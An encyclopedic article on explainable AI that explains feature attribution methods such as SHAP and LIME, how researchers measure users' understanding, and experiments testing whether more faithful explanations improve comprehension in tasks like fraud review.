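# Explainable AI and user comprehension in high-stakes decisions

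## What does it mean to explain an automated decision, and to understand the explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Interest in it has grown as banks, hospitals, employers and public offices have started to act on predictions that nobody can check by reading the program. An explanation may be a chart, a coloured image, a sentence or an example, and it usually accompanies a single prediction. Most researchers score explanations by computation, and fewer run experiments with the people who use them.

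In an invented example, a fraud analyst at an online shop reviews a $400 payment. The screen shows a risk score of 0.87 and, below it, a chart with six bars. A long red bar is labelled "delivery address first used today", a shorter red one "third order in an hour", and a green one "customer for four years". The analyst must approve or block the payment. If the analyst approves a fraudulent payment, the shop loses the goods and pays the card company a surcharge. Blocking an honest customer may lose the shop the sale and, later, the customer.

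Real analysts have worked with very similar screens. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three professionals charts of the six largest contributions out of 111, sorted by size and described in plain language, with red for those that raised suspicion and green for those that lowered it. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with the same merchant and analysts, and added a third button that passes a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. A score of 0.87 would not normally have reached any of these people, because the merchant's system automatically approved payments scoring below 500 out of 1,000 and declined those above 617. They mostly saw the uncertain cases in between.

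### The model and its explanation

The risk score comes from a model, a mathematical rule that engineers fit to past payments with known outcomes and then apply to new ones. Each fact the model uses, such as the age of the account, the hour of the order or the distance between two addresses, is called a feature. If the engineers have calibrated the score, about 87 in every 100 payments with a score of 0.87 turn out to be fraud. Jesus and colleagues note that users sometimes read the score as the model's certainty, taking values near 0 or 1 as sure and values around 0.5 as doubtful.

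The merchant's model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, each a branching series of simple questions. A person can follow one small tree but not a whole forest, so the forest is a black-box model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) defines a black box as a calculation that is either too complicated for a person to understand or kept secret by its owner. A company can end the secrecy by publishing the formula, but the calculation will be just as complicated.

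The bar chart is a post-hoc explanation, computed by a separate program after training for a model that was not designed to be readable. It is a feature attribution, which lists how much each feature contributed to one output (Shapley values are the best-known kind). A person can read the workings of an inherently interpretable model directly, because it might be a short table of points or a single small tree. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that consequential decisions call for inherently interpretable models, and that explaining black boxes afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the two cannot differ, but this does not guarantee that a reader will understand it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, ask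 whether all models labelled "interpretable" are equally so. A tree with four questions is plainly easier to read than one with four thousand.

The chart also covers only one payment. A new delivery address raised this score, but the same feature might hardly count in another order, such as a December gift. Doshi-Velez and Kim define local interpretability as knowing the reasons for a specific decision, and global interpretability as knowing the patterns that hold across the whole model. They expect local interpretability to matter for justifying a decision, and global interpretability for science or detecting bias. The two may differ in more than scope. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) connects them to a distinction in the theory of knowledge between understanding why one thing happened and understanding a subject as a whole, and raises the possibility that these draw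 on different mental processes.

Some automated decisions need no explanation. Machines sort post by its codes without one, because an error does little harm or because long use has shown the system to be reliable. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanation comes from "incompleteness", meaning that the people who build a system cannot write down everything they want from it. For example, a fraud model's training target may not include treating two neighbourhoods alike. An analyst who keeps seeing a postcode among the red bars can at least notice the omission.

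### Two questions in one word

The word "explainable" covers two claims, and either can be true without the other. The first is that the red and green bars in the chart match what actually drove the model's score. This is called faithfulness, fidelity or correctness. The second is that reading the chart lets the analyst do something that was impossible before. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describe the promise of XAI as resting on both, because an explanation has to reflect the model accurately and that accuracy then has to turn into human understanding.

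The US standards agency NIST (2021) lists "meaningful" (individual users can understand the explanation) and "explanation accuracy" (it correctly reflects the system's process) as separate principles. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call understandability "orthogonal to faithfulness". A complete print-out of the forest would be perfectly faithful, but staff at a fraud desk couldn't use it. A chart that always showed the delivery address as the reason would be easy to read and often false. Neither property guarantees the other. More faithful explanations might still help people on average, but only experiments can show whether they do.

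Loose vocabulary hides the gap between explaining a decision and understanding the explanation. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 user studies, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) report that researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability", "understandability" and "transparency" interchangeably. A researcher can therefore show that a method is faithful and say it makes a model "interpretable", and a hospital manager may take this to mean that the doctors will understand it.

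### Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and some accounts treat it as entirely mental, which would put it beyond the reach of experiments. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) proposes defining it for this field by what a person can do, and names six groups of abilities. At the fraud desk, recognising means knowing that 0.87 is a risk score and that red means riskier. Assessing means judging whether the score is reasonable for this payment, and predicting means anticipating how the model will score the next one. Intervening means changing an input, or the system itself, to get a different result. Explaining means giving the causes of the score or describing how the parts of the model produce it. Designing means specifying such a system from its components.

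The later abilities tend to be harder, but the order is not strict. A programmer may be able to explain exactly how the score was calculated but not know enough about fraud to judge whether it was sensible. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier et al., 2023) makes a similar distinction between "enabledness", knowing how to do or decide something, and "comprehension", knowing that something is so.

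*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) formalises the proposal: a member of the target group understands the thing explained if and only if that person has at least one of the relevant abilities. Taken literally, this condition is easy to meet, since an analyst who knows only what the colours mean would satisfy it. The definition becomes useful once someone specifies which ability a given reader needs.

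Explanations have three broad audiences: developers, who build and repair the model; professionals such as fraud analysts, doctors and loan officers, who use it to make decisions; and the people they decide about, such as the shopper whose card is declined. Speith and colleagues describe a hiring system with all three. An applicant named April wants to know why the company rejected her and whether it treated her unfairly, so she needs to assess a single output. The hiring manager, who is responsible for the decision, may need to know how the system generally uses information about applicants. The developer needs to be able to change how the system works. April might also want to know what to change in her next application. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar input that would have received a different decision, would help her with that more directly than a list of contributions.

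Audiences also differ in time and expertise. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at a hospital bedside, where the user must grasp an explanation quickly, with an investigation of discrimination, where someone may be willing to spend hours on it. They also suggest that experts may prefer a larger and more sophisticated explanation if it confirms facts they know. Orgad and colleagues add policymakers and auditors, who act on summaries of the whole system and seldom on single cases.

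### How researchers measure understanding

In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output. The tester shows the person payments with their explanations, hides the scores, and counts how often the person correctly says whether the model flagged each payment. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. In a related test, counterfactual simulation, the person sees the output and says what must change for the model to give a different output.

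A person can pass such a test by following a recipe, and *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that replicating a process does not necessarily imply understanding it. Amarasinghe and colleagues object that people at work rarely have to guess what a model will output, so the skill is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for good decisions. Baer and colleagues accept that success on the test may not carry over, but defend it as a minimal requirement because explanations that cannot support prediction under controlled conditions are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. That defence holds up well for claims about understanding the model but is weaker for claims about decisions, since an analyst could use the red bars as a list of places to look and decide better without ever learning to predict a score.

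A stricter test is to have people state the model's rule in their own words. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, included such questions in a test for users of a tool that checks hiring algorithms for bias. Fact questions, which asked about terms, made up 16 per cent of the marks, simulation questions 36 per cent, and free-explanation questions 48 per cent. They relied mainly on open answers because multiple choice can overestimate understanding when people guess or recognise an answer they could not have produced. Asking people to state the rule can underestimate understanding, because it can miss those who have picked up a pattern but cannot put it into words.

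Decision accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out right, comes closest to what an employer cares about. But it can fail to measure understanding at all, because an experienced analyst may decide well while ignoring the chart. It can also hide what errors cost. In the data of Amarasinghe and colleagues, 15 per cent of the payments were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would have been right 85 per cent of the time. They instead used percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have brought in. Under their settings, blocking an honest $100 purchase counts as a loss of $80 and approving a $100 fraud as a loss of $300. Whichever measure researchers choose, they need a comparison with AI-only support, in which people see the prediction without an explanation. Otherwise they may credit the chart with an improvement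 that came from the score.

Accuracy alone does not show how people use advice. Suppose a model advises correctly on 80 payments out of 100. One analyst always follows it and gets 80 right. A colleague rejects ten pieces of good advice and ten pieces of bad advice, and also gets 80 right. Measures of reliance distinguish the two analysts. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, which the first analyst did all 20 times and the colleague did ten times. Under-reliance means rejecting the AI when it is right, which only the colleague did. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) uses the term "trust calibration" for knowing when to trust a model and when not to, but measures of reliance record behaviour and can miss the reason for it. Someone may reject bad advice because they know about fraud and still have no idea how the model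 works.

Self-report is the quickest method. Researchers ask people to rate, from one to five, how well they understood the explanation or how useful it was. These ratings record impressions, and can miss cases where people feel informed but are not. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) warns that a study that uses only surveys might rate an empty explanation as highly as one that people can act on. Questionnaires are still the natural way to measure states that only the person can report. Cognitive load, the mental effort that a task demands, is partly such a state.

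Confidence and trust need to be measured with separate questions. Confidence is how sure people are of their own decision, and trust is their stated belief that the AI system is dependable. An analyst may trust the model and still hesitate over a payment, while another who thinks the model is poor may block the same payment with complete certainty because they recognise the address from an earlier fraud. The literature often blurs the two, as when Doshi-Velez and Kim write that trusted systems "have the confidence of human users". Amarasinghe and colleagues asked analysts about their confidence after each decision and also counted how often they escalated a payment, which gives a behavioural sign of doubt. Neither confidence nor trust amounts to understanding. Baer and colleagues observe that a user may come to trust a system more after seeing an explanation, yet still not know how the system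 works.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim, who complained that researchers largely judged interpretability on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it", developed the usual framework for sorting these tests. It separates them into three levels by who takes part and what they do.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, a program computes some property of the explanation, such as its faithfulness or brevity, without involving people. This costs little, but Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly when people have already tested the type of model, when the method is immature, or when an experiment on human subjects would be unethical. Human-grounded evaluation gives real people a simplified task, such as forward simulation. Lay volunteers can do it, which allows large samples. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do all or part of their actual work, as when fraud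 analysts review real payments. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the explanations in this kind of evaluation to be compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people would have helped.

Realistic experiments tend to have few participants. Both fraud experiments had three analysts, too few to divide into groups, so Amarasinghe and colleagues randomly assigned payments to the different conditions and had all three analysts work through every condition in sequence. The effects of practice and fatigue can then mix with the effect of the explanation. A forward-simulation study with two hundred lay people can avoid this problem by dividing them into groups, but its participants have no experience of stopping fraud.

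Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match their claims to their level of evaluation, so that anyone who claims to improve decisions in a hospital tests those decisions in a hospital. They leave open which computed measures can stand in for which real tasks.

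## What does a feature attribution say about a decision?

Each bar on the fraud analyst's screen is an estimate of how far one fact moved the risk score. To produce it, a program has to work out what the score would have been without that fact. Most models need a value for every feature, so whoever writes the program must decide what to substitute for the missing one. That decision can determine whether a feature gets a long bar or none at all.

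### The Shapley value

The usual attribution method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on one another. For a model, the features are the players and the output is the winnings. A coalition S is a set of features that the calculation treats as known, and the value function v(S) is the model's expected output when only those features are known. This is usually the model's average output when no features are known, and it is the actual score for the case when all of them are.

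Suppose a small fraud model has two features, a new delivery address and the number of orders in the past hour. Its expected score is 0.15 with neither known, 0.45 with only the address, 0.25 with only the order count, and 0.87 with both. If the address comes first, it adds 0.30 and the order count then adds 0.42. In the reverse order, the order count adds 0.10 and the address adds 0.62. Neither order is more justified, so each feature's Shapley value is the average of its two contributions, which is 0.46 for the address and 0.26 for the order count. These values add up to 0.72, the difference between 0.15 and 0.87.

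With d features, the attribution to feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what i adds to that coalition. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

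This average is appealing because it satisfies four axioms, which *The Explanation Game* (2019) lists. Efficiency means that the attributions add up to the total being shared. Symmetry means that two features that always contribute the same amount get the same attribution. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. Linearity means that when two games are combined, their attributions combine in the same way. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and justified it with a uniqueness proof. Among explanations that add one number per feature to a base value, only Shapley values match the model's output on the case, give nothing to missing features, and never lower a feature's attribution when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more. But the proof assumes that a value function has already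 been chosen, and most of the later disputes are about which one to use.

### KernelSHAP and LIME

An exact calculation needs the value of every coalition, and d features form 2ᵈ coalitions. The online merchant's model has 111 features, so the calculation would need about 2.6 × 10³³ values.

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP works from a sample instead. The program draws coalitions at random, fills in the absent features and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear formula in which a feature contributes a fixed amount whenever it belongs to the coalition. Those fixed amounts are the estimated Shapley values. The formula must reproduce the base value and the actual score exactly. For all other coalitions, the program weights the errors by

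(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, a coalition of one or three has a weight of 0.25 and a coalition of two has 0.125. Small coalitions reveal what a feature does nearly alone, and large ones what it adds when almost everything else is known, so both ends count for more than the middle.

The estimate depends on which coalitions the program happens to draw. A common remedy is to draw each coalition together with its complement. This works well in practice, and *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) explains why by showing that paired sampling gives exactly the same estimates as a more elaborate formula that includes interactions between pairs of features.

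*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, a slightly older method that also fits a simple formula to altered copies of the case. For an email, the program removes words at random, gets the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a linear formula limited to a handful of words, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The user chooses how many words to allow and how quickly a copy's weight falls as it differs more from the original.

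LIME weights its samples by closeness to the case, and KernelSHAP by the size of the coalition. LIME's numbers need not add up to the score. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's settings are rules of thumb, which can break the properties in their uniqueness proof. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju see less difference between the two methods in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022). They treat KernelSHAP as one instance of a general method that chooses a neighbourhood around the case and fits a simple model to the complex one inside it. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that no linear formula may be faithful if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, although LIME can measure how well its formula fits and report that to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting introduces uncertainty, which a plain bar chart does not show.

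### Filling in an absent feature

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the example of a model that outputs x1 and ignores x2. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data the two always have the same value. For the input (1, 1), the model outputs 1. The average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

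One way to fill in an absent feature is to draw from its marginal distribution, using all the data regardless of the known features. Another is to condition on the known features, drawing only from cases that match them. The two methods give different results when only x2 is known. Marginal filling still draws x1 at random, so the expected output is 0.5. Conditional filling sets x1 to the value of x2, which it always equals, so the expected output is 1.

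| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, only x1 known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, only x2 known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution to x1** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Attribution to x2** | **0** | **0.25** |

Under marginal filling, x1 adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and x2 never adds anything. Under conditional filling, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25. Both pairs add up to 0.5, as efficiency requires. But the marginal chart correctly indicates that the model does not use x2, while the conditional chart would lead a reader to think it does.

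The conditional result doesn't breach the dummy axiom, even though x2 does nothing in the model. Janzing and colleagues point out that the axiom applies to the value function, not the model, and under the conditional value function, knowing x2 does change the expected output. They think this makes it the wrong value function. A model's inputs cause its output, however they are related in the outside world, and the effect of setting one input by hand corresponds to marginal filling. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the conditional version and used the marginal one as a convenient approximation, assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal version the correct definition, and attempts to "improve" the approximation a mistake.

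Marginal filling also has a drawback, because it feeds the model cases that never occur, such as (1, 0). A model that multiplies x1 by x2 gives the same output as the original model on every real case, yet its marginal attributions are 0.25 and 0.25 instead of 0.5 and 0. The difference comes entirely from how the two models treat impossible inputs. Conditional attributions are identical for both models, but they are much harder to compute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown, so a program must estimate it. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi found the results highly sensitive to sparse data.

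A designer can also fill in absent features without averaging. With a fixed baseline, absent features take their values from one reference case. If the reference is (0, 0), the attributions in the original example are 1 and 0. If it is (1, 1), both are zero, because the case does not differ from its reference. Counterfactual filling takes the values from cases with a different outcome, such as payments that the model cleared. In the example only (0, 0) qualifies, so the attributions are again 1 and 0. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compare eight such variants, none of which made analysts' decisions more accurate. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every study should report this choice, because an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it.

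### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither marginal nor conditional attribution is best in general. Marginal attributions are true to the model because they credit only features that the model uses. Conditional attributions spread credit over features that carry the same information, which makes them true to the data. The choice between them depends on whether the reader wants to know about the model or about the world its training data describes.

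Their evidence for the marginal version comes from a model of loan defaults, trained on records from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, set the top features to their average values one after another, and tracked the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model was linear. In a linear model, a feature's marginal attribution is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is almost exactly what the test measures. The result does confirm that an applicant who acts on conditional attributions may change things that the model ignores.

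For the conditional version, they used gene activity in patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, simulated a drug response from those 40, and trained a model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes because they also credited genes that the model had dropped, which a biologist looking for genes to test would want.

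Conditional attributions can also expose a proxy. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index still received some weight in the conditional attributions, because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. A lender who has removed a protected characteristic from a model might want the same warning, although Chen and colleagues admit that an ordinary correlation analysis would also provide it.

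They consider the marginal version right for most explanations, which aim to explain the model. The fraud analyst's case is less clear, because the analyst has to check whether the model's score makes sense and also decide whether the payment is fraudulent, which depends on facts outside the model.

### How researchers score faithfulness

No dataset comes with the correct attributions attached, so researchers test for signs of faithfulness.

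In a deletion test, a program removes features from the case in order of attributed importance and plots the model's output, or its certainty, after each removal. If the model depends most on the features ranked highest, the curve drops early and the area under it is small. An insertion test starts from an empty case and adds features back in the same order, so a large area is better. Both tests assume that the program can remove a feature without side effects, which raises the problem of the absent feature again. In the two-feature example, marginal removal of x1 lowers the expected output to 0.5, while marginal removal of x2 changes nothing, so the marginal attributions score better. With conditional removal, the output stays at 1 until both features are gone, so the test can't be used to distinguish them. Baer and colleagues report that these scores vary with the method of removal and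 the class that the model predicts, and that results can differ between versions of the test. The scores also reflect qualities other than faithfulness, such as how compact the explanation is.

Stability under perturbation measures how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues divide the change in the attributions by the change in the model's output, which reduces the penalty on an explanation when the output also changes. The assumption is that similar cases should have similar explanations. But if a model has a sharp threshold, similar cases on either side of it can rightly have different explanations, and an attribution chart that never changed would get a perfect score.

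Sparsity measures how concentrated an attribution is on a few features. One formula divides the sum of the attributions' absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if a single feature gets all the credit, and about 10.5 if 111 features share it equally. Researchers value sparse explanations on the assumption that they reduce readers' cognitive load. The score does not measure whether the explanation matches the model.

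Researchers who build their own data can choose which features determine the answer, train a model, and measure how well the attribution overlaps with those features. Baer and colleagues observe that this test assumes an accurate model must have learned to use the intended features. Suppose the designer of the two-feature data computes the answer from x1. A model that uses only x2 would still be right every time, but an attribution that correctly credited x2 would fail the test.

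The scores can also conflict. None of the eight Shapley variants that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared was best on every measure. Variants that concentrated credit on fewer features did better on insertion but were more sensitive to small changes in the input.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Even a perfectly computed attribution may not tell a reader how the model behaves near the case, for instance whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a method is complete and linear, a reader who sees only its attributions cannot be sure of answering such questions better than a random guess. Complete is another word for efficient. Linear here means that if a model merely adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only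 on its own function. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the case. For all such methods, any rule for reading the attributions has a worst-case sensitivity and specificity that add up to at most 1, and a coin toss also achieves 1.

Suppose that a model scores applicants by income alone, that the average score is 0.4, and that an applicant earning $50,000 gets 0.6. Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, so the attribution to income is +0.2. It would be the same whether the score was rising, falling or flat with income at $50,000. The attribution compares the applicant with the average, but the applicant wants to know how another $1,000 would change the score. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that more of the feature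 would raise the score, and a zero attribution does not imply that the model is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that made the second inference, taking Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. The baseline data must include values outside the neighbourhood in question, which they almost always do. The range of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with different behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and for them SHAP gives the right answer. The theorem describes the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable for models trained on real data. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, varied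 single features by up to a tenth of their range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

Their alternative is to change the feature many times and observe the model's output. This works but takes many evaluations. In one illustration with ten features and a limit on how fast the model's output can change, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect over 90 per cent of real sensitivities without false alarms.

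Feature attribution can fail for simple models too. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes assigning attributions to groups. This would remove the disagreement in the two-feature example, because both methods assign 0.5 to the pair.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, set a more modest requirement, that an explanation should give its reader some information about the model's other predictions. They consider all the models of a given type that would have produced this applicant's score, then keep only those that would also have produced this explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other people than the full set could. If it rules out no patterns,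 the reader learns nothing from it about how the model treats anyone else.

By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The marginal SHAP values for an applicant depend only on the model's average output and its output at points that share at least one feature value with that applicant. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite set of other people in tiny regions that share no value with the applicant, and predict anything for them without changing the explanation. Adding any finite number of explanations does not help. SHAP becomes informative if the trees have a known maximum depth. Similarly, slopes are informative only if they cannot change arbitrarily fast.

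These results depend on the assumptions that the features are continuous, the program computes the SHAP values exactly, and the reader knows nothing about the model except its type. The reader may also rule out only what is logically impossible, not what is unlikely. This last condition is severe, since an engineer might reasonably consider a wildly irregular tree improbable. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version to future work. In practice every tree has some maximum depth, but the person who receives the explanation is seldom told what it is. The positive result is also weak, because an informative explanation may exclude very little. Günther and colleagues recommend supplying the missing facts about the model along with the chart. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into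 a standard format.

### Disagreement and debugging

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues found that 84 per cent of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Both explanations can be correct if the methods answer different questions, as in the two-feature example, where two correct calculations give different results. Sampling error can add to the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree more often. This spares users some confusion, but explanations that agree can still be misleading.

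Defenders of attributions reply that developers use them to find faults, and that an attribution can be a useful clue even if it isn't proof. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94 per cent of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The explanation revealed a fault that the accuracy figure had hidden, and showed what to fix. Günther and colleagues accept this use, because an occasional false lead does little damage in debugging or exploring data.

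The experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues limit the defence, because one of their two tasks was a debugging task, finding out whether a model responds to a feature it should ignore, and SHAP did poorly at it. A large attribution is still a reasonable place to start looking, but a small one does not show that the model ignores the feature. The defence also depends on someone testing what the attribution suggests. A developer can delete the word "Posting", retrain the classifier and see what happens. A rejected applicant cannot rerun the model, and a fraud analyst with a queue of payments usually cannot either.

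## Do more faithful explanations lead to better understanding?

Developers who pick the explanation method with the best deletion score, a measure of faithfulness, assume that more faithful explanations help people understand the model better. Until recently, the evidence came mainly from image studies, in which researchers scored existing methods and tested whether people did better with the higher-scoring ones.

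### Early studies with images

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six kinds of heat map on 1,150 online participants. Each participant studied five images with the model's output and a heat map, then predicted the model's output for seven new images without heat maps. Participants did this three times. One comparison group saw no heat maps, and another saw maps that a program had drawn, without using the model, to mark whatever stood out in the picture.

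One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. By the last session, participants without heat maps predicted 63 per cent of its outputs correctly, compared with 84 per cent for those who had learned from Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from the last layers of an image-recognition network. Some heat maps also helped participants predict the outputs of a model that sorted leaves from two plant families, though less. None helped with a model that often confused two species of fox.

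Deletion scores did not predict these differences. The relation between faithfulness and usefulness was weak and possibly negative, and some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful for the dogs and the leaves. Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps fail on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the model used but not which features it detected there. A reader may learn that the ears mattered without learning whether the model responded to their width or their pointed tips. Consistent with this, heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, however faithful the maps were.

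*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to judge whether a model had labelled a photo correctly. The study scored each heat map by how much it overlapped a box that people had drawn around the object. These scores barely correlated with users' accuracy; the correlation was at most 0.22, where 1 is perfect. But overlap doesn't measure faithfulness, because a faithful heat map of the husky model would highlight the snow and score poorly.

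In another, more informative comparison, they showed some users heat maps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a photo without using the classifier. On photos of everyday things, these users were right 72.1 per cent of the time, against 72.6 per cent with Grad-CAM and 72.4 per cent with no heat map. A map with no connection to the model did about as well as a real explanation, probably because people could check the label themselves by looking at the photo.

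Baer and colleagues object that the methods in such studies often differ only slightly in faithfulness, and also differ in appearance, sparsity and complexity. They also review three experiments, on birds, architectural styles and logic puzzles, in which deliberately wrong explanations made people less accurate. However, participants were working with the AI's advice, so they may have changed how much they relied on the AI without understanding it any less.

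### Varying faithfulness alone

To isolate the effect of faithfulness, Baer and colleagues designed a task in which participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge or intuition. The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, looked at randomly fluctuating curves of 200 points. Each curve contained a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) that was 30 points long and placed at a random position. The random fluctuations produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so the one that determined the class was hard to find without help.

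A heat map highlighted the part of the curve that determined its class. It did not reveal the class, so participants still had to examine the curve beneath the colour. The "AI's" classifications came from the rule rather than an actual AI, so the researchers knew exactly what a faithful explanation would look like. They made the explanation less faithful by sliding the highlighted region sideways until it covered only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the peak or valley, keeping its colours and general appearance the same.

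Each participant saw explanations at only one level of faithfulness. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the classification of 20 more without feedback. Guessing would get half of them right.

| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean accuracy | Named the rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
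| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

The researchers set their benchmark in advance at a loss of ten percentage points, or two extra errors in 20. Compared with perfect explanations (100 per cent overlap), accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70 per cent overlap and 16.5 points lower at 55 per cent, and both differences were statistically clear. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, because the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Between 70 and 55 per cent, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and the researchers could rule out a loss of ten.

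Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent, below which further errors make no difference. The averages are weaker evidence for a threshold than they seem. A group that scores 54.4 per cent can hardly fall further, because guessing would score 50. Scores fell by 6.6 and 8.1 points over the two steps above that level, so a steady decline that stops at chance would fit the averages about as well.

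The individual scores support the threshold better. With perfect explanations, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, nobody got more than 15. Less faithful explanations reduced the number of people who found the pattern, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Because every participant had a heat map, the experiment cannot show whether the misplaced highlights were merely useless to the lower groups or drew them away from a pattern they might have found on their own.

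### Readers of perfect explanations

Of the 51 people with perfect explanations, 28 gave fewer than 16 correct answers, and many of those scored near chance. The heat map showed them where to look, but they had to work out for themselves which features mattered. When asked afterwards what pattern the AI used, only 14 of the 51 described the peaks and valleys. Most of the others named something else, such as the overall trend of the curve or the position of the highlight. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heat map, not the curve.

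Participants' ability to predict the model did not always match their ability to state its rule. Of the 23 high scorers, 12 named the rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. The nine may have learned to use the heat map without forming a correct idea of the model, or they may have had trouble putting an abstract shape into words. In the 85 per cent group, 17 people named the rule but only eight of them scored 16 or more. Some of this mismatch may be noise, since a passing mention of "peaks" could count as correct. People who knew the rule may also have applied it to the wrong stretch of curve because the highlight had shifted.

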